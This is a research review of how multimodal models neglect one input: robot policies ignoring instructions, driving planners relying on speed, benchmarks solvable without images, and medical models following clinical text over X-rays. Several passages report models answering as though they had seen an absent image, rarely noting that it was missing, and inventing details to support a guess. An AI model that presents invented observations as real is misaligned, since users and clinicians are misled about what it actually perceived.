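*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that the first stage of training fixes how well a deep network can combine its inputs, and that a model trained on text first will fail to learn information that is only available from the inputs together. It also warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks don't transfer to the deep ones used in practice. But its controlled experiments used stereo images and several views of the same object, so the claim about text is an extrapolation. The strong form of that claim now looks doubtful, since Lotfinia and colleagues found that some VLMs do change their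 answers when the X-ray changes. Training on text first makes a model more likely to neglect the image, but how much of that neglect remains depends on the later training data.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Models can also neglect text. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built on VLMs, choose a robot's movements based on camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". People usually record the training demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene, so the model can often identify the task from the scene alone.

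*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) describe the problem with the conditional information introduced earlier, this time with the scene as the known channel:

I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

If every scene has only one task, the scene leaves no uncertainty about the instruction, so a policy that ignores instructions can fit the training data as well as one that follows them. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, the scene leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and a policy that ignores instructions can fit the data worse. *APT* adds that the policy that ignores instructions is simpler, so training tends towards it.

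LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, allows a direct test. In three of its four suites, each scene has a single task, but in the Goal suite several tasks share a scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one policy with instructions and another without. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) took a different policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and translated its English instructions. The figures are success rates:

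| LIBERO suite | Lian and colleagues, with instructions | Lian and colleagues, without | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% | 64.0% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 97.9% | 15.2% |

Training a policy without instructions shows only that the shortcut is available. Translating the instructions shows how much a normally trained policy depends on them, and the results are similar. Translation into French barely affects performance on Object, where the scene reveals the task, but performance collapses on Goal. The Spatial result shows that a policy can depend on the wording of instructions even when it could have learned the tasks without them.

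Lian and colleagues also trained policies on two large collections of real-world demonstrations. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these errors comparable, but the error was about 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions evidently carried some information there.

Changing an instruction's meaning is a more demanding test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" and changed other tasks similarly. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. Blank instructions left OpenVLA-OFT's results on the Object suite largely unchanged. The paper reports a significant drop only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse on the Goal suite under translation.

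In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave policies strings of meaningless letters instead of instructions, and the robot arm made nearly the same movement as before. When they removed the bottle the arm was supposed to pick up, it still reached for the empty spot. So these policies were using the camera poorly too, and seem to have recognised the scene and replayed a memorised movement.

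A stronger and more recent policy, π0.5, has the same weakness. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept LIBERO's scenes and wrote new instructions for them. Success fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a new object, the policy succeeded 29.3% of the time. When it named a new destination, the policy failed in all 260 attempts and never redirected the arm there. Training on 56 demonstrations of one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, which suggests that the robot was able to perform the movement. Lack of variety in the training data probably contributes to the failures. *LangGap* cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

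Overall scores have improved since the first of these tests. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) lists averages of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for a policy called VLANeXt on LIBERO-Plus, which varies lighting, camera angles and other conditions as well as language. But the standard language test in LIBERO-Plus only rewords the instructions, so a policy that ignored them would pass easily. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), by contrast, success on reworded instructions ranged from 51% to 82%, so at least the weaker policies depended on the exact wording.

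An instruction can also have too much influence. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that respond to a familiar instruction by moving towards where the object used to be, even though the camera shows that it has moved. Text then overrides the image, as it does in many VLMs. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that visual features associated with a task pushed the planned action towards the shortcut in the early layers of other policies. Later layers brought the action back into line with the instruction in only some models.

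The order of training also matters. *SCAP* (2026) reports that when developers first train a policy's movement-producing part on only one channel, that part can lose some of its ability to combine images and instructions later. This is closer than the stereo experiments to how VLMs are trained, with text first, although it concerns only one part of the model.

### Driving by speed alone

In self-driving research, a model can rely on a few numbers about the car's own motion instead of its camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied planners, programs that predict the path a car should take over the next three seconds. Researchers usually scored planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by comparing the predicted path with the one the human driver took. The car was driving straight in 73.9% of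 the data, so its current speed and direction often gave a good prediction.

A small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and driving command, but no images, missed the human driver's path by 0.35 metres on average. Two well-known planners that also used cameras, VAD and UniAD, missed it by 0.37 and 0.46 metres. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around the car, yet its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its paths became wildly impractical.

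A planner should use a car's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds, but speed does not show whether the road bends. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. This happened in 2.9% of cases for the network without images, 2.5% for VAD and 1.6% for UniAD. The cameras did help with staying on the road, which the usual measures had not shown.

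## Benchmarks that can be answered without the image

The driving planners scored well partly because the usual measures rewarded predictions they could make from the car's speed alone. Benchmarks for vision-language models often have a similar weakness. These benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the text of a question may contain enough clues for a model to pick the right answer without the image.

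This problem already affected VQA, a 2015 collection of questions about photographs. Models scored well on it by guessing the most common answer to each type of question, according to *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026). In 2017, Goyal and colleagues released a new version that paired each question with two images that had different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both, such as "yellow" whenever it is asked a banana's colour, so it can score no more than 50%. A 2018 follow-up, VQA-CP, gave the training and test sets different common answers, so that guesses learned in training would fail on the test.

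Many newer benchmarks have no such pairs. They use multiple-choice questions, and the options add clues of their own.

### Clues in the wording and the options

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,706 medical questions from six collections, including the image quizzes of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They gave models different parts of each question. Random guessing would score about 22%.

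| What the model received | Average of 13 open-model set-ups | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |

Even the options alone helped the models somewhat. In the MedThinkVQA collection, the correct answer is the single longest of the five options in 38.5% of questions, compared with the 20% at most expected by chance. A small language model that Wang and colleagues trained to guess from the options scored 58% on that collection. The length clue is concentrated in a few collections, and across all six the correct option is the single longest about as often as chance predicts.

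The researchers removed one type of clue at a time to find out which types affect the models' answers. They tested 16 or 17 model set-ups on each question with and without the clues, keeping the correct answer the same and including the image both times.

| Clue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option longer than the rest | 306 | −6.6 |
| Correct option set apart by a location, direction or similar phrase | 101 | −4.8 |
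| Wrong options with implausible words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.5 |
| Arrows, circles and other marks drawn on the image | 200 | −1.8 to +0.2, by model family |
| Background details such as occupation or travel | 302 | −1.3 to +0.3, by model family |

Rewriting an option can make a question harder in other ways, such as by making a wrong answer more plausible, so Wang and colleagues also tried shortening only the correct option. Models that received just the options then chose it 6.8 points less often. This supports the idea that length itself matters, though shortening the option may also remove details that hint it is correct. GPT-5.4 depended on length less than most of the other models. Its accuracy fell by 1.8 points without the length clue, a change small enough to be due to chance.

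The case description is often a much stronger clue. When it already lists the symptoms, history and test results that lead to a diagnosis, the image adds little. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with and without images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. Clinicians who rated the two collections judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text.

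Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" with five options, so a model without the image should score about 20%.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
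| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer without an image. The other four models clearly got useful information from the text. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20%, the level expected from guessing, so the clue must have been in the original set of options. The question writers may have chosen wrong answers that resembled the right one, which would let a model pick the diagnosis that had the most in common with the others. The models may also have seen these questions in training and learned which answer went with each set of options. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score by only ten questions and didn't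 change o4-mini's, so it provides only weak evidence that models remember the position of the answer.

NEJM and JAMA questions, like most benchmarks, are available online, so it is hard to rule out that models were trained on them. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks. This would be expected if the model had been trained on those questions or similar ones, but the evidence is indirect.

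### How much accuracy remains without images

In the same study, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. They removed the images or videos but kept the rest of the prompt the same. The models usually answered as though they had seen an image. On average they kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, ranging from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

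These percentages overstate the effect because they don't account for guessing. A model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the image, and guesses at random without it, keeps 71% of its accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. If we first subtract the 20 points expected from guessing from both scores, it kept 52%, which is still a lot for a test of how well models interpret medical images.

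*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from a broader test with harder questions. Across 28 models and 1,116 science questions, the average score was 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. In the runs without an image, the models pointed out that it was missing only 9.2% of the time.

A model's score without images also depends on whether the prompt says the image is missing. Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, comparing this approach with leaving the image out and not mentioning it. The model was less accurate on all three when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions in 30 subjects, it scored lower in 23 subjects and higher in five when asked to guess.

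Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model that behaves as if it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when prompted to guess. That may be right, but they tested only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked it to write down its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. There is stronger support for the practical conclusion that a designer who screens questions only with a guessing prompt will miss some that models can answer from the text.

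Refusals like GPT-4o's cause the opposite problem, because they hide how many questions a model could have answered from the text.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers. On the private test set, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

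The small model is unlikely to have memorised the test answers, since its developers released it about nine months before the benchmark came out. It must have learned patterns that link the wording of the questions and options to the answers. The comparison with radiologists favours the model, because it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The comparison doesn't show who is better at reading X-rays, but it does show that a model can top this benchmark without seeing the X-rays.

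It also doesn't show that the frontier models answered in the same way. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave 500 X-ray questions from ReXVQA to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models averaged 61% accuracy without the X-rays and 74% with them, so the X-rays helped, although the models could reach most of that accuracy from the text alone.

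### Filtering out the weak questions

One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean, which works as follows:

1. Every model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images, and the prompt does not mention that they are missing.
2. The researchers delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
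3. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied it to three benchmarks with three models. The arrows show each model's accuracy with images before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
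| MMMU-Pro (30 subjects) | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The method removed about three quarters of each benchmark, even MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

Many of the deleted questions may in fact require the image, because a model can guess the right answer by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). With four options, the figure is about 58%. The removal rates of 74% to 77% are well above this, so the text does contain clues, but luck could account for a large share of the deletions.

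The share of deleted questions also grows with the number of models. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to ten sets of questions with their five models, and it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. Pure guessing would have flagged 69.9%. The actual figure was lower partly because some models declined to answer or returned nothing. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this figure is more meaningful.

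A lower score after filtering is not good evidence that a model ignores images either. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 five-option questions from the image, and on the other 40 it gives whatever answer it would have guessed without one. It gets 8 of those 40 right by luck, so it scores 68%. Without images, it guesses on all 100 and gets 20 right. Filtering removes those 20 questions, which include 12 that it could have answered from the image and all 8 lucky guesses. It now scores 48 out of 80, or 60%, although it uses images exactly as before.

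Filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a competent model will usually fail to match it with or without the image, so the filter keeps the question. Wang and colleagues' filtered benchmark, also called MedQA-MM, may have this problem. They selected and repaired 1,000 of 4,432 candidate questions. Accuracy without images fell to 5.2%, far below chance, because the selection had removed questions that models could answer without them. Accuracy with the image, question and options was only 26.6%. Medical experts reviewed 70 of the models' errors and attributed 29 to a problem with the question or its data, 21 to faulty reasoning and 15 to a misreading of the image. This small review suggests that a low score on a filtered benchmark partly reflects bad questions.

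B-Clean's changes in ranking are weak evidence too. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text clues had inflated the original rankings. But after filtering, the two models were only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM, where they had been almost level before. Asadi and colleagues also warn that the filtered scores are only for comparing the models used in the filtering. The filter removed questions that those models had answered correctly without the image, but a newly released model might answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone.

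*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) allows for coincidence more carefully. The researchers studied three small models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano, on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had removed questions that language models could answer without images. On 20.2% of the 1,500 questions, the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. By shuffling the no-image scores among the questions, the researchers estimated that 17.0% would match by coincidence. The excess of about 3 points was mostly in mathematics and science. All three models were right without the image on only 26 questions, so the original filtering seems to have worked fairly well, at least for models of this size.

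### Repairs that let models ignore the question

Removing text clues does not guarantee that a benchmark tests how well a model combines the image with the question. Madaan and colleagues studied 23 benchmarks by replacing either the image or the question with one from another test item, while keeping the original answer options. They took a majority vote among three open models from the Cambrian-1 family. The results for three benchmarks show how much the pattern can vary:

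| Benchmark | Correct image and question | Correct question only | Correct image only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general) | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

On MMBench the models hardly needed the question. In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows two animals living in symbiosis, and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". A model can choose the option that fits the picture even if the question asks where the giraffe is.

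Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the image and the question. One of them, POPE, is much like Goyal and colleagues' pairs because it includes questions with "yes" and "no" answers about the same images. Even among these four, some types of question were easier to guess. In a set based on COCO, a large collection of photographs, the models scored 54% on questions about relative position when they had the right question and the wrong photograph, compared with 32% when both were wrong.

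Madaan and colleagues argue that efforts to remove text clues inadvertently created these image-only shortcuts. Several benchmarks designed to make the image necessary, including MMStar and MMMU-Pro, do have such shortcuts. The study mostly compares different benchmarks and does not test one before and after its text clues were removed, so it cannot establish that removing them created the shortcuts. Newer models show the same pattern. Qwen3-VL 8B, from late 2025, scored 88% on MMBench normally and 75% when given the wrong question.

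Similar flaws affect tests of whether a model notices that a question is unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a simple classifier could identify every unanswerable question from the text alone, because the designers had made those questions by removing options or using standard phrases. In part of another benchmark, TUBench, the image alone was enough, because covering the evidence had left visible traces.

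### What a score without images says about the model

If a model scores well on a benchmark without the images, the benchmark is a poor test of image use, but the model may still use the images when it has them.

The two scores set a lower limit on how often the image mattered. GPT-5 scored 80.9% on the NEJM questions with images and 67.6% without, so on at least 13.3% of them it was right with the image and wrong without it. On the 175 questions that clinicians thought needed the image, the lower limit is 28.6%. The true share of answers that depended on the image could be much higher, because the model may also have used the image on questions it could have answered from the text. Measuring that share requires a test in which the image and the text lead to different answers, such as an image swap.

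The same models can benefit much more from images on one benchmark than on another. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, images raised average accuracy by 77 points on questions about scanned documents but by only 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM. The models could not have done so well on the documents if they ignored images in general. The 1-point figure probably understates how much MedXpertQA-MM's images can help, because the researchers limited most models to very short answers. When Asadi and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason at length, it gained about 22 points from the benchmark's images.

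Recent benchmarks with fewer text clues show larger gains from images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the benchmark's basic questions when the image was removed. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, most of them from 2026, on 522 open-ended tasks about images and videos, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images and videos, it scored 6.6% and solved only four tasks on all three attempts. Most of its successes without them were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up details to support it. For at least 47% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with the image or video and failed without it.

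## When clinical notes contradict the image

Removing images from benchmark questions gives only a lower limit on how often a model's answers depend on them. A more direct test is a *conflict case*, in which two inputs support different answers. For example, an X-ray might show fluid around the lungs while the note beside it describes a healthy chest. The model's answer can match only one of them, so it indicates which had more influence.

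### Longer text and wrong suggestions

When text and image agree, more text usually means better answers. Buckley and colleagues sorted their picture puzzles into ten groups by the length of the text. In the group with the least text, often just "What is the diagnosis?", GPT-4V Turbo did no better with text and picture than with the picture alone, and it did worse than the human respondents. It overtook them after the third group. In the group with the most text, it did as well without the picture as with it. Its accuracy rose by a relative 10% or so with each step up to a group with longer text, and three other models gained between 9% and 12%.

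The human respondents averaged 49% and did no better on puzzles with longer text. Buckley and colleagues see this as a contrast with the models, but the long-text and short-text groups contain different puzzles. If harder pictures tend to come with longer text, the text could help people even though they score no higher on those puzzles.

In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues compared 18 models with expert clinicians on complex cases. The best models often matched the experts at listing possible diagnoses, but all the models' performance dropped much more than the experts' when they had to choose one. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the models relying too much on text that did little to distinguish between the possible diagnoses.

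The test with a fictional colleague, described earlier, added a wrong suggestion to puzzles that GPT-4V Turbo had got right from the picture alone. The model adopted the suggestion 68% of the time and gave a different wrong answer only 5% of the time. An invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease had an even larger effect, leaving accuracy at 6.8%. The model often reinterpreted the picture to fit the suggested disease.

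These drops start from 100% because the researchers selected only puzzles the model had already answered correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses among five options. Relying on the text was also somewhat reasonable, since the model did better across all the puzzles with text alone than with pictures alone.

### Swapping text between patients

*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more systematic test called Selective Modality Shifting, which works for any yes-or-no diagnosis. The test replaces either a patient's image or their text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. If swapping the text changes the model's answers and swapping the image does not, the model relies on the text.

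In a test of six open models on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans from a glaucoma collection, swapping the text pushed accuracy far below chance, while swapping the image had little effect. Models with medical training had the same weakness, although it was milder in Med-LLaVA.

In 2026, Restrepo and colleagues ran the test on eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the 1,000 chest X-rays described earlier. The table gives accuracy for five of the models. We calculated the last column from the text-only scores.

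| Model | Matching X-ray and text | Text only | Opposing X-ray | Opposing text | Opposing text, if the model used only text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The researchers always scored answers against the original patient's label. When they swapped the X-ray, that label still matched the text, so a high score in the "opposing X-ray" column means the model stuck with the text, not that it was robust. A model that used only X-rays, and read them as well as GPT-5 did without text, would have scored 0.67 with opposing text and 0.33 with an opposing X-ray.

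The last column follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and classifies the text correctly 83% of the time. The swapped text comes from a patient of the opposite class, so whenever the model is right about that patient, it is wrong about the patient in the X-ray. With two equally common classes:

accuracy with opposing text = 1 − accuracy with text only = 1 − 0.83 = 0.17

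GPT-5's 0.18 is therefore almost exactly what a model that ignored the X-rays would score. With 1,000 cases, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The calculation also explains why the strongest models' scores seem to drop most. The better a model is at classifying the text, the lower it scores when the text describes another patient. MedGemma scores nine points above the text-only prediction, which suggests that the X-rays had some influence on its answers.

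Restrepo and colleagues also report a *negative flip rate*, the share of initially correct answers that a change in the input turns into errors:

negative flip rate = (cases right before and wrong after) / (cases right before)

The researchers report a rate of 0.62 for GPT-5 with opposing text, which doesn't fit their accuracy figures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 65% of all cases must have flipped from right to wrong, which is at least 78% of the cases it first got right. Dividing by all cases, as the formula in their 2025 paper does, would explain Gemini 3 Pro's reported rate of 0.66 but would not fully explain GPT-5's. The accuracy scores are therefore a safer guide than the reported rates.

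### Labels that come from the reports

The answers that followed the text may not have been mistakes. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection whose labels were extracted by software from the radiologists' reports. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text they gave the models both as a radiology report and as clinical history. If it included the report's findings, the models were given the same document that determined the correct answers.

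Labels from reports can differ a lot from what radiologists see in the images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies. One radiologist labelled the report summaries without seeing the images, and five others labelled the images without seeing the reports. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they treated uncertain findings. Kappa was 0.29 for "no finding", the label closest to Restrepo and colleagues' normal class.

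In 101 of the 500 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Reports on intensive-care patients often leave out an enlarged heart unless it has changed. In 49 studies, the report label was positive for oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) but the image label was negative. In some of these, the reporting radiologist knew from an earlier X-ray that the patient had oedema and described it as "decreased", but the remaining signs were too faint for someone who had only the new image. We can't use these figures to work out how many of the 1,000 labels are wrong, because some of the disagreement came from different labelling instructions and Jain and colleagues used a collection other than MIMIC-CXR.

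The test's labels are imperfect, so even a model that read every X-ray perfectly would probably lose marks, and GPT-5's score of 0.67 from X-rays alone may understate its ability. Following the text was also the better policy when the text and X-ray belonged to the same patient. But imperfect labels can't explain why GPT-5's answers barely changed when the researchers swapped in an X-ray of the opposite class.

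The neutral prompt did not warn the models that the text might belong to someone else, but a version that told them to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference. Ideally, a model would point out when a medical image does not match the clinical text, and *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested whether older models noticed such mismatches. Claude 3.5 did best, detecting 35.0% of them, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for Qwen2-VL.

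### Irrelevant reports from the past

Hospital software can also add old records to a prompt automatically. To study the effect, Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each patient, dated 3 to 12 months before the X-ray. Four were about other parts of the body: the brain, abdomen, wrist and knee. The results in the reports were always the opposite of the current diagnosis, so a patient with an abnormal chest X-ray had normal earlier results.

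| Model | Accuracy with no old reports | Accuracy with five old reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The frontier models' performance fell only slightly. A normal knee X-ray gives no information about the lungs, so the larger falls among weaker models suggest that the general tone of the records influenced them. However, the fifth report described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the present one. Radiologists compare new chest X-rays with earlier ones, so that report was relevant but misleading.

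The frontier models' resistance to old reports does not show that they used the X-ray. The prompt still included the current text, which was usually a good guide to the answer, so a model could ignore both the old reports and the image and still score well.

### One X-ray with different contexts

The MC-CXR benchmark, by Lee and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. A radiologist checked the main finding on each of 240 chest X-rays and overruled the report's label in 26 cases. For each case, the radiologist also chose a wrong finding that was clinically plausible but absent from the current report. The models had to pick one of 12 labels, such as pneumonia, oedema or "no finding".

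Each model gets the X-ray first alone, then with reliable or misleading context. The context can be the reason for the scan (the clinical indication), an earlier report, a preliminary note, an earlier X-ray or an arrow drawn on the image. In the misleading texts, the radiologist replaced the real finding with a wrong one but kept other details, such as location and severity. The misleading earlier X-ray came from another patient who had the wrong finding, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the real finding.

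Lee and colleagues use two measures. The *switch-to-wrong rate* is how often context overturns an answer that was correct from the X-ray alone:

switch-to-wrong rate = (right from the X-ray alone, wrong with context) / (right from the X-ray alone)

The *context-aligned error rate* is how often the new answer is the one the misleading context suggests:

context-aligned error rate = (switched answers that give the misleading label) / (all switched answers)

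A model that becomes erratic whenever its prompt gets longer would have a high switch-to-wrong rate but a low context-aligned error rate. A model that follows misleading notes would score high on both. These are the averages for ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Added context | Switched to wrong, reliable version | Switched to wrong, misleading version | Switched answers that adopted the misleading label |
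|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Across all models, 74.6% of the answers that changed after misleading text switched to the misleading label (713 of 956), compared with 17.6% of those that changed after misleading images and arrows (78 of 443). If a changed answer landed at random on one of the 11 wrong labels, it would match the misleading one about 9% of the time. The text therefore strongly steered answers toward the label it suggested, while the visual context mostly moved them to other labels.

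The reliable versions help separate these effects. Another patient's X-ray overturned 6.5 percentage points more of the correct answers than the patient's own earlier X-ray did, so most of that switching had little to do with the misleading finding. The difference between misleading and reliable preliminary notes was 65 points. Some switching after reliable context may still reflect real evidence, because an authentic earlier report or X-ray can show a condition that has since changed.

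The models read these X-rays poorly from the image alone, with accuracy ranging from 8.3% to 35.8%. Choosing at random among the 12 labels would give 8.3%. Llama-3.2-11B got 20 of the 240 cases right, exactly the number expected from guessing, so a note that changed one of those 20 answers may have only overturned a lucky guess. Following the note is reasonable when a model can't interpret the X-ray.

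Luck matters less for the stronger models. GPT-5.5 got 73 cases right from the image alone. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, about 58 of those were real successes and 15 were lucky guesses. In a repeat run, misleading preliminary notes overturned 56 of the 73. Even if those included all 15 lucky guesses, the notes overturned about 41 of the 58 real successes. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between text and images stayed at about 56 points when they included only models that scored at least 20% from the image alone.

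That gap doesn't necessarily mean the models preferred text. A model can only adopt the misleading label from another patient's X-ray if it recognises the finding there, and these models often failed to recognise findings even in the current X-ray. A misleading note describes the wrong finding in words, while a misplaced arrow only points to the wrong spot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how easy it was to recognise the wrong finding in the misleading images.

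Better image reading seems to help when the text is misleading, at least in one case. NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small model specialised in chest X-rays, had the highest accuracy both with the image alone (35.8%) and with each kind of misleading text, including 20.4% with preliminary notes. MedGemma-1.5-4B, which also has medical training, fell from 31.7% with the image alone to 12.1% with those notes.

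The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not report that the note and the X-ray disagreed. Prompt wording also matters, since GPT-5.5 switched answers less often when Lee and colleagues told it to prefer the image when the two conflicted.

### How clinical history helps and misleads radiologists

Radiologists are expected to use clinical history, so some influence from text is desirable. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* and concluded that clinical information generally makes radiologists' readings more accurate. In one study, telling readers exactly where an injured limb hurt raised their accuracy from 72% to 80%. The studies were of moderate quality, and two found no change in accuracy. The benefit can also be small. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which clinical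 information raised five radiologists' average accuracy on plain X-rays from 77% to 80%.

Clinical notes can also mislead. In a 1981 study covered by the review, giving readers a history that hinted at the abnormality raised their detection of subtle findings on chest X-rays from 38% to 84%. The readers also reported nine abnormalities that were not there, all of them suggested by the history. In another study, radiologists read CT scans before and after seeing the doctor's request. The request contained wrong information in five cases, and in three of those the report became less accurate after the radiologist saw it.

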